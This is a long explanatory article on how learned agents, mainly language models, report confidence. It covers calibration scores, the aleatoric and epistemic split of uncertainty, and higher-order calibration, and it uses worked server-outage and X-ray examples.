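# Distinguishing sources of uncertainty in learned agents' confidence reports

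## What a confidence report says and what it leaves out

A confidence report is a learned agent's statement of how likely its answer, action or hypothesis is to be right. A learned agent is a trained system that takes in observations and chooses answers or actions. Today it is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, working alone or with tools such as web search or a command line. Getting a report from such a model can be as simple as asking for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ended each multiple-choice question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 meant complete certainty and 25 meant a random guess among four options.

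People want these numbers because fluent prose is a poor guide to whether a model is right. If the numbers are trustworthy, a company can let an agent act on the conclusions it is more sure of and send the rest to a person. But a single number doesn't show why the agent is unsure. An agent may be 70% sure because it has not looked at something, because two explanations fit everything it has seen, or because its instruments are poor. The report is "70%" in all three cases, although the sensible next step differs.

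### Calibration and how to score it

The usual standard for a confidence report is calibration: claims made with confidence p turn out right in a fraction p of cases. In the weather example that Gopalan and Hu (2025) use in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Write c for the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then calibration requires

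Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p that the agent uses.

This is a property of many reports taken together. Nobody can check a lone "70%" against a lone outcome.

Calibrated numbers are valuable because people can act on them at face value. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so carrying one is better whenever p is above 0.1. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than follow such a rule as if the forecast were exact. They also prove the converse, that a forecaster is calibrated if taking its numbers at face value is the best policy for every possible decision.

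Real agents are never perfectly calibrated, so researchers need a measure of the shortfall. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the reports into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of reports in bin m and n the total. An ECE of 0.05 means that stated confidence misses the actual success rate by five percentage points on average. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared distance between each report and its outcome:

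Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and an agent that answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25.

An agent that is right in 70% of cases and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its reports don't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells an example from DeGroot and Fienberg in which one of two calibrated weather forecasters always announces a 50% chance of rain.

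Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes the constant agent from one that reports 95% on half of its answers and 45% on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Both agents are right 70% of the time and have an ECE of zero, but the constant agent's Brier score is 0.21 and the discriminating agent's is 0.1475. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) describes the standard way to account for the gap, which splits the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration (zero for both agents), a term for the overall success rate (0.21 for both) and resolution, which is subtracted and measures how well the agent tells easy cases from hard ones. Resolution is 0.0625 for the discriminating agent and zero for the constant agent.

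*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) also shows that ECE, when measured on a finite sample, can favour the constant agent over one that states the true probability of each case. Small changes in the forecasts can also change ECE sharply. Gopalan and Hu take two equally common cases, one always a success and the other always a failure. A forecaster who gives both 50% has an ECE of zero. Moving the forecasts slightly in the right direction, to 50.1% and 49.9%, raises the ECE to 0.499. Sorting forecasts into bins does not fix this, because the result then varies sharply with the number of bins. An ECE figure is therefore best read alongside a Brier score, and both alongside plain accuracy.

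### Five reasons to be unsure

None of these scores bears on why an agent is unsure. Five reasons matter most for agents that answer questions and act:

- A missing observation is a fact that bears on the answer, could be obtained, and has not reached the agent. Is the pharmacy open on the public holiday? Nobody has rung to ask.
- Ambiguous hypotheses are two or more explanations that fit all the available evidence. The street is wet at six in the morning. Either it rained or the cleaning lorry came past, and no one was awake to see.
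- Noise is random error in observations, or randomness in the outcome itself. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight at each attempt has noisy readings, and averaging several helps. A coin toss has a random outcome, and no amount of staring at the coin beforehand will help.
- Model ignorance comes from what the agent failed to learn or cannot work out, and has nothing to do with the particular case. One of the questions in *ConfidenceBench* asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The answer is fixed and in print, and a model working from memory either has it or does not.
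- Request ambiguity is uncertainty about what the user wants, because the request has several valid readings. On a Wednesday, "book a table for next Friday" could mean in two days or in nine.

How an uncertainty is classified depends on what the agent can do. If the model is given a copy of the novel, its ignorance of the fifth word becomes a missing observation, which it can fix by looking at the page. This list is finer than the traditional split between aleatoric uncertainty, which more knowledge cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which it can.

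Separating the reasons for uncertainty is useful because they call for different responses. Lin and colleagues pair an ambiguous instruction with a request for clarification, a gap in the model's knowledge with a search or a handover to someone else, and an unreliable tool with a repeated query or a check against another source. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) chooses which sources of uncertainty to study partly because each should lead a system to act differently. It also notes that a language model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert will divide its probability among several correct answers, which some popular uncertainty measures wrongly count as doubt.

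Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that an agent should explain in words why it is unsure, which options remain, and what further information would help.

### One outage, three versions of 70%

An agent looks after a company's servers. One of them stops responding, and the agent reports that a disk failure is 70% likely to be the cause. The only other possible cause is a network failure.

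In case A, the agent has not yet looked at any evidence about this outage. Its 70% is the base rate, the share of the company's past outages that came from disks. The agent lacks an observation, so it should read the machine's log, which records which component failed and will move the figure to 100% or 0%.

In case B, the base rate is the same, but the agent has read everything, including the log, and found only traces that either fault would have left. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence, raises the probability of whichever hypothesis made the evidence more likely. Here both made it equally likely, so the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, stays at 70%. No available test separates the two faults. The agent should keep both hypotheses open, perhaps by moving the work to another machine on another network, and should not order a new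 disk as if the disk were known to be at fault.

In case C, disks and networks cause outages equally often, so the agent started from 50%. A sensor that is right 70% of the time, whichever fault is present, then indicated the disk. The posterior is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

In this case the uncertainty comes from noise, and measuring again can reduce it. If a second, independent reading also indicates the disk, the posterior becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. If it indicates the network, the two readings cancel and the agent is back at 50%. The readings must be independent because a sensor with a stuck component would repeat its first reading, right or wrong, and the agent would learn nothing from the repeat.

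All three reports can be perfectly calibrated. If the disk is at fault in 70% of many outages of each type, each report has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. Tuning the agent's numbers cannot distinguish the three cases, and neither can another score of the usual type. Gopalan and Hu note that most common measures of calibration error and loss depend only on the joint distribution of stated probabilities and outcomes. That distribution is the same in all three cases.

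The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) prove that an agent that acts once and wants the best average result needs to keep nothing from its evidence except the posterior. In the outage, this means that if the only choice left is which part to replace, 70% is all the engineer needs, and cases A, B and C call for the same repair. But the proof assumes that the agent cannot gather more evidence. If the engineer can also read the log, the value of doing so depends on what the log might show, and the probability of a disk failure contains no information about that. A policy of always investigating further when unsure would not solve this, because it would work well in A and C but waste the whole afternoon in B.

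### How well current models do with one number

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) is the most careful general measurement of how well agents report even one kind of uncertainty. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan of analysis in advance. It tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

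That nine-point average combines errors in both directions. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o got 36% right while stating 86% confidence on average. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance test, o3 got 98% right and stated 76%. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and people show it too.

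Puzzles and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real probability. The models' average stated confidence rose from 34.2% for the one-year margin to 80.5% for the 20-year margin, while the real probability rose much more, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

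Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Some of them may have memorized the life tables, since over half of the answers from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of this. But memorization is probably not the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one answer and still had an ECE of 0.040.

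The two hard tests are hard for different reasons. Lifespans are random, so even the best possible guesses would fall within LifeEval's margins only 56.8% of the time on average. The law school puzzles involve no chance, so a model that gets one wrong has failed to work out the answer. The models were overconfident on both tests, and an overconfidence score doesn't distinguish between underestimating how random the world is and overestimating their own ability at logic.

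Newer models have improved on some tasks. On a test of telling AI-made portraits from photographs, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that some models available in June 2026 stated confidence up to 29 points above their accuracy, while for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, the gap was 0.1 points. But the Ultra version of the same model was overconfident about which mathematics problems it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked it to pick open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 problems that passed an audit, it gave itself a 61.7% chance on average and solved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered "50%" every time. Letting the model choose its own problems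 probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the list will favour problems whose difficulty it underestimated. Its forecasts were still somewhat informative, since a problem it solved had a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than one it failed to solve.

The hard-easy pattern also persists in recent systems. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on questions about changes in land seen from satellites. On questions that a model could answer by computing from recorded variables, Gemini 3 Flash was 91.8% accurate and its average confidence was 94%. On questions that needed a map, its accuracy fell to 66.1%, but its average confidence fell only to 91%. Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident on both types of question.

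Developers give users little help in judging how far to trust a particular model's percentages. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (2026) reviewed the technical reports for major releases since GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics in any.

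## Splitting uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts

The traditional way to report more than one number is to divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from chance, and an epistemic part, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) repeats the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but have too little data to trust that estimate. The 50% chance is roughly aleatoric uncertainty, and the doubt about the 20% is epistemic.

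The split has been useful for agents that explore an environment. It is much less useful for a language model diagnosing a single case, because whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what the agent can still find out.

### The entropy decomposition

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, it is

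H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Certainty has an entropy of zero, a 50% chance has an entropy of one bit, and a 70% chance has 0.88 bits.

One probability has only one entropy, so the split needs several models that all fit the training data reasonably well. A common way to get them is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. The result is an ensemble. Each member gives its own probability for the case at hand, and the calculation then takes three steps:

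1. Average the members' probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Compute the entropy of each member's probability separately, and average those entropies. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part.

As a formula, for M members with probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I(Y; θ)

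Here Y is the outcome and θ indicates which member is right. The last term is the mutual information between Y and θ, which is how much learning θ would reduce the entropy of Y on average. It is zero when the members agree and grows as their predictions diverge.

Three ensembles with the same average show how much a single 70% can hide:

| Members' probabilities | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
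|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Seven members at 1, three at 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

In the top row, the members have entropies of 0.47 and 1 bit, which average 0.73. Knowing which member to trust would reduce the uncertainty by 0.15 bits on average. In the middle row, it would not reduce the uncertainty at all. In the bottom row, every member has zero entropy, so all of the uncertainty is about which member is right.

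*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces the popularity of this formula to Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis. The formula follows from the chain rule of entropy, so its algebra is not in dispute, but researchers disagree about whether "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are the right names for its two terms.

### Agents that watch noise

Reinforcement-learning researchers had a practical need for the distinction. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and in many environments rewards are too rare to find by luck. A common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for surprise, usually measured as the error in its prediction of what it will see next. The bonus encourages the agent to leave rooms it can already predict, but it also attracts the agent to anything random, because practice never makes noise predictable. Researchers call this the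 noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel, and the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

The entropy decomposition suggests a fix, which is to base the agent's bonus only on the epistemic part of its uncertainty. Suppose an agent watches tosses of a coin and starts with every possible bias equally likely. Before the first toss, the total uncertainty about the next result is 1 bit, of which 0.28 bits are epistemic. If half of the tosses come up heads, the total stays at 1 bit however long the agent watches, but the epistemic part falls to 0.06 bits after ten tosses and 0.007 bits after a hundred. An agent rewarded for total uncertainty will therefore keep watching the coin, while one rewarded only for the epistemic part will soon have a reason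 to leave.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained several networks to predict the next observation and rewarded an agent for the variance between their predictions. With enough data, all the networks learn to predict the same average for a noisy screen, so their disagreement shrinks even though the noise does not. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, instead trained a network to predict the size of its own error and subtracted this estimate of the noise from the agent's exploration reward.

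The two parts can also guide different choices. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) let a designer penalise noise separately from errors in the learned model when searching for a policy. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) used epistemic uncertainty to direct an agent's exploration and aleatoric uncertainty to steer it away from risky actions.

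These agents have two advantages over a language model answering a question. They can return to the same situation many times, which gives an ensemble data to converge on. They are also learning how the environment works in general, which is what the ensemble's members differ on.

### What the epistemic term misses

The agent in the server outage knew all the relevant probabilities: the base rates, the reliability of the sensor and the traces that each fault leaves. An ensemble of such agents would agree perfectly, so the epistemic part is zero. The split therefore doesn't distinguish case A (log unread), case B (nothing left to read) and case C (one reading from a noisy sensor), because in each case the total uncertainty is 0.88 bits and all of it is aleatoric.

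The formula counts uncertainty as reducible only if learning about the model would reduce it. In case A, the log has information about one outage but none about how outages work in general, so the uncertainty counts as irreducible. This seems odd, because reading the log would remove all of the uncertainty. Of the five reasons for being unsure, the epistemic term covers only model ignorance. The rest count as "aleatoric", including not having read a log that the agent could open in a second.

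Language models pose a further problem because a company normally deploys one model, not an ensemble. Asking that model the same question a hundred times doesn't separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. If 70 of the answers name the disk, the agent can estimate the average probability and hence the total uncertainty, but every row of the ensemble table would produce the same 70 answers. Researchers therefore have to create variation, for instance by training several small add-ons to the model's weights or by changing the prompt, and their choice affects what the resulting spread measures.

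As a result, papers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of input clarification ensembling, which adds different clarifications to an unclear question and compares the answers. The method's inventors compute how much entropy the clarifications remove and call that amount "aleatoric", although they also suggest removing it by asking the user. Another group varied the worked examples in the prompt and called the entropy that good examples remove "aleatoric" and the entropy that persists "epistemic", which is the reverse of standard usage. Anyone comparing published "epistemic" scores for language models should check which quantity each paper computed.

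Even with a real ensemble, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can be hard to distinguish. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric score was about as good as the epistemic one at spotting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task, and the two were also about equally good at predicting where human annotators disagree.

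The epistemic term also poorly predicts how much uncertainty more data would remove. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested this on models simple enough for exact calculation and found large errors when the models had seen little data. The term relies on the model's own predictions of future data, which are often wrong after only a few observations. Yet choosing training examples by the epistemic term often gives better results than choosing them by total entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because the term tracks how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation, which is nearly all that a learner choosing one example at a time needs.

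In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that mutual information should instead be read as an estimate of regret, the extra error a predictor makes compared with the best possible predictor. They therefore propose judging such scores by how well they identify regret, whereas most evaluations use indirect tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs. This tests model ignorance more directly, but it still doesn't cover the unread log.

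### The dispute over definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues think that conflicting definitions are a more basic problem than bad estimates. They list seven schools of thought on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean and show that some contradict each other even in toy problems. In one such problem, a learner has concluded that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely. By the mutual-information formula, it has one bit of epistemic uncertainty, the maximum, because the two remaining models disagree completely. But some researchers hold that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the learner rules out models. By that standard, this learner has almost none, because it has ruled out every bias except two. The main source for this second view is Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Their axioms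 reserve the maximum for a learner that considers every bias equally likely, to which mutual information assigns only 0.28 bits.

For an agent that has to act, the mutual-information answer seems better here, because a single toss would settle the question and the agent should account for how valuable that toss is.

The term "aleatoric" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line misses many points, and more data won't improve the fit much. One school calls the leftover error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another calls it epistemic because fitting a curve would. A practitioner who follows the first school may dismiss the error as noise and never try a curve.

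For language-model agents, the most important argument of Kirchhof and colleagues is that the same uncertainty can be called aleatoric or epistemic when the agent can ask follow-up questions. The conversation so far leaves some uncertainty about the right answer. This uncertainty is aleatoric because the existing text can't reduce it further, but also epistemic because the agent can reduce it by asking the user a question or searching for a document. When the agent stops asking, the remaining uncertainty becomes aleatoric until the agent thinks of another question. Kirchhof and colleagues take this reasoning from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

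In place of the split, they propose three lines of research:

- *Underspecification uncertainty* arises because the user has not said enough. Either the task is unclear, which is request ambiguity, or some background fact is missing. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries are ambiguous in such ways. Training on more data will not remove this kind of uncertainty, because the missing information is with the user.
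- *Interactive learning* means choosing follow-up questions that help with the problem at hand. The agent has to consider what the user is likely to know and when more questions will do more harm than good.
- *Output uncertainty* covers how an agent conveys the doubt that remains. Besides an explanation in words, Kirchhof and colleagues want tests of whether the possibilities that it lists are the ones that the model was actually weighing, since it could simply recite a list that often appears in similar texts.

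They concede that the old terms are useful in training, especially for choosing which data to label, and that plain numbers are better when the reader is another program. They also suggest that an agent could choose its questions by estimated mutual information. An agent that does so is still measuring reducible uncertainty. The follow-up argument is a convincing case against labels that ignore what the agent can do next, but it gives no reason to stop estimating how much a particular question would help.

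### The statisticians' longer list

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from statistics. In their example, the result of a die throw is pure chance to someone who knows nothing about the throw, but predictable to someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation. Whether the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on which variables are in the data.

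They work this out for omitted variables, facts that affect the outcome but that nobody recorded. Let Y be the outcome, x what the agent has seen and Z what it has not. The variance of the outcome then splits as

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])²]

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the agent knew Z, and the second is the uncertainty that knowing Z would remove. Suppose disks cause 90% of outages in old machines and 50% in new ones, and that old and new machines fail equally often. An agent that doesn't know a machine's age should report a 70% chance that a disk caused its outage. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Knowing the age would remove 0.04 of this on average, leaving 0.17.

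These probabilities are the same as in the ensemble of 0.9 and 0.5, so the entropy again splits into 0.73 and 0.15 bits. But the 0.15 bits now measure how much uncertainty the agent would remove, on average, by learning a fact about the case, which it can get by reading the label on the machine. The calculation is the same whether the unknown is a model or a missing observation.

In the example, a missing fact can also make the agent overconfident. If the machine is new, the true probability is 50% and the variance is 0.25, more than the agent's 0.21. Its reports may be overconfident about every new machine even if they are calibrated over all outages.

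Gruber and colleagues add several sources that sit awkwardly in the two-way split:

- *Measurement error in the inputs.* A blurred photograph adds to the uncertainty that a sharp one would leave. More blurred photographs in the training set will not restore the missing detail, but a better camera would.
- *Errors in the recorded outcomes.* If the right answer is "yes" in 90% of cases and annotators mislabel one case in ten at random, "yes" appears in only 82% of the records. A model that learns perfectly from them will report 82%, and a larger set of equally bad records will not correct it.
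- *Missing records.* A model that learns only from complete records may be wrong about cases with incomplete ones, if the two groups differ.
- *Changes after training.* Experts at different institutes who classify people's occupations agree on only 57% of them, while agreement within an institute is about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained at one institute will not transfer cleanly to another.

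Neither category fits the error caused by mislabelled records. The error is epistemic because it comes from what the model failed to learn, but more data of the same kind won't remove it, so someone has to check the records.

Gruber and colleagues also argue that the two parts do not simply add up, even when a straight line is the correct model. The width of a prediction interval is then proportional to σ√(1 + h), where σ is the size of the noise and h is larger where the data determine the line less precisely. If σ is 1 and h is 0.25, noise alone would give a width of 1 and estimation error alone a width of 0.5, but together they give 1.12, not 1.5. The variances σ² and σ²h do add up, so the objection is weaker than it looks. It does show that the parts are not independent, because the estimation term contains σ², so noisier data also make the agent less certain about the line.

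### Reducible by what?

Several researchers keep the idea of reducible uncertainty but insist on saying what would do the reducing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever a stated experiment can remove. An experiment can be anything with an informative result, such as a question to the user, a web search or another sensor reading. Its value is the expected information gain,

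gain = H(before) − average of H(after), weighted by how likely each result is

The expected information gain of an experiment is the mutual information between the unknown and the experiment's result. The standard epistemic term is the special case in which the unknown is the model. When a request is ambiguous, the experiment is a clarifying question, and the gain is the entropy that the user's reply would remove on average. Uncertainty that no available experiment can remove is in effect aleatoric, and a large amount of it is a good reason to abstain.

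In a paper that first appeared in December 2024, before the critique by Kirchhof and colleagues, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". For an agent facing a decision, they define uncertainty as the loss it expects from its best available action. This uncertainty is entropy when the agent must state a probability and is scored by logarithmic loss, and variance when it must guess a number and is scored by squared error. The reducible part is the expected fall in this loss as the agent gets more data. It depends on the loss function, how the agent learns from data, and the policy it uses to gather data, so anyone who refers to reducible uncertainty has to state all three.

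Both proposals separate the outage cases that the standard formula could not. Suppose the agent must replace either the disk or the network card, so that it starts with a 30% chance of replacing the wrong part:

| Case and available observation | Standard epistemic term (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance of a wrong repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read the log | 0 | 0.88 | 0% |
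| B: nothing left to read | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| C: one more sensor reading | 0 | 0.10 | 30% |
| C: two more sensor readings | 0 | 0.19 | 21.6% |

In case C, one more reading carries information but can't improve the repair decision. If it indicates the disk, the agent replaces the disk, as it would have done anyway. If it indicates the network, the agent is back at 50%, and either part is an equally good choice. Two more readings do help, because together they can outweigh the original one. An agent that judged its options by entropy alone would overrate the single reading, and one that looked only one step ahead would miss the value of taking two. This is why Bickford Smith and colleagues want the decision and the data policy specified before anyone calls an uncertainty reducible. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier likewise argue that no measure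 is best for every purpose, though they keep the traditional names and fit the measure to the task's loss.

Alamri and colleagues extend the point from observations to other resources. They argue that one should always ask whether more data, a more flexible model or more computation would reduce an uncertainty. They trained small neural networks on an artificial problem whose true probabilities they knew. Networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than they should have been, and extra data did not help, so under the traditional view the excess would have counted as noise. Wider networks removed it. In another run, a network with few training examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain while bringing it closer to the truth. A fall in uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned something.

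Sale and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct defence of the old vocabulary. They argue that the split was always relative to a modelling setup and that the critics have found flaws in particular formulas. The remaining disagreement is largely about words, since both camps accept that the same uncertainty can be reducible in one setup and irreducible in another, and that an author has to state the setup. An agent's confidence report should therefore name the observation that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than only label the uncertainty. "Reading the log would probably settle this" is more useful to an engineer than "my uncertainty is epistemic" because it identifies what to do next.

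Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that producing such a report requires someone to list the possible sources in advance, and that collecting the clarifications or documents needed to measure each one can be expensive. The list can also be incomplete. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the analysis contains the right variables and categories. If a server is down because its power supply failed, an agent that considers only disks and networks will divide 100% of its probability between two wrong answers, and its estimates of information gain will be wrong too. Reserving some probability for "something else" would help, but the agent would still not know what to test.

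The agent also has to predict what each observation would show before making it. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the estimate can be no better than the simulated data it is based on, and that the errors are likely to grow as the agent plans further ahead. Faults outside the model make this worse because, as Lin and colleagues point out, introspection on a model cannot estimate the noise in its tools. An agent that wrongly believes the log names the failed part will report 0.88 bits of reducible uncertainty when the true figure is zero, even if its 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty therefore has to be checked separately, which higher-order calibration attempts to do.

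## How a report on each source could be calibrated and checked

Suppose a model predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast, and it gives the same 50% chance to every scan in a large set. Every scan might be unclear, with half of all doctors ordering a cast for it. In that case, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Or half of the scans might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't tell them apart. Then the uncertainty is epistemic, because a better model would remove it.

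Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use this example to explain why ordinary calibration can't certify a claim about the source of uncertainty. If one doctor labels each scan, half of the labels are "cast" in either set, so the 50% prediction is perfectly calibrated in both. More scans with one label each would only repeat the same even split. A second, independent opinion on every scan separates the two sets at once:

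| Labels from two doctors | Ambiguous set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Both "no cast" | 25% | 50% |

### Predicting a mixture of probabilities

To support a claim about the source of its uncertainty, a model has to predict more than one probability for each case. A higher-order predictor gives each case a mixture, a list of possible probabilities with a weight on each. The right mixture puts all of its weight on 50% for the ambiguous set, and half on 100% and half on 0% for the mixed set. An ensemble is already a higher-order predictor, since it has one probability per member with equal weights, but nothing ensures that its mixture matches anything in the world.

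Higher-order calibration is the requirement that it does. Write f\*(x) for the true probability in case x, f(x) for the predicted mixture, and [x] for all the cases that receive the same prediction as x. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, for every x,

f(x) = the distribution of f\*(x′) over the cases x′ in [x]

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, under higher-order calibration, the aleatoric part of the entropy formula equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all cases that receive the same prediction. This is because the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the probabilities in the predicted mixture, and higher-order calibration means that these match the true probabilities in the group, in the same proportions. Likewise, the epistemic part equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from their mean. The theorem requires no assumption about how the data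 arise, whereas the usual guarantees for Bayesian methods require the truth to be among the hypotheses the model can represent.

True probabilities can't be observed, only labels, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a version of higher-order calibration that uses k independent labels per case. In this version, called kth-order calibration, the model predicts how the k labels will divide, and the prediction has to match how they do divide. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. For a yes-or-no question, a predictor with perfect kth-order calibration is within 1/√k of full higher-order calibration, by their measure of the distance between mixtures.

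Two labels are enough if we measure aleatoric uncertainty by 4p(1 − p), which has the same range as entropy in bits. Two doctors who each say "cast" with probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the aleatoric part is twice their rate of disagreement. Estimating entropy takes more labels, because it depends on more than the mean and variance of the true probabilities.

The simplest way to achieve kth-order calibration doesn't change the original model. One takes some cases with several labels each, groups them by the model's existing prediction, and turns each case's labels into a share, so that a scan on which four of five doctors wanted a cast counts as 80%. The collection of shares in a group becomes the new prediction for every case that falls into it. The general bound that Ahdritz and colleagues prove requires about 74,000 pairs of labels per group to estimate 4p(1 − p)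 to within 0.1 with 95% probability. Far fewer are enough if one only counts disagreements, about 740 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error.

### How well it works on images

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as trucks and deer, with at least 50 people's labels for each. They treated the split of those labels as the true probabilities, used half of the images to calibrate an existing network, and measured the average error of its aleatoric estimates on the other half:

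| Method | Error in aleatoric entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 label per image | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| 2 labels | 0.307 | 91.2% |
| 5 labels | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| 10 labels | 0.088 | 91.2% |
| 50 labels | 0.026 | 91.2% |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 | 93.2% |

The ensemble was the most accurate classifier, but its estimates of its own uncertainty were no better than two labels per image could provide. More labels improved those estimates without changing the accuracy. The images with the highest epistemic share were mostly objects at odd angles or in tight crops, which people recognise easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures on which the annotators disagreed.

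A second test used FER+, about 36,000 photographs of faces with ten labels each for the emotion shown. The error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.041 with ten. The true aleatoric uncertainty averaged about 0.6, so with one label the method missed essentially all of it, because a single label can't show disagreement. The very low errors at the end of both tests make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the "true" probabilities came from about 50 labels on CIFAR-10H and from ten on FER+. An estimate built from the same number of labels shares their sampling error.

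### Letting the model see someone else's answer

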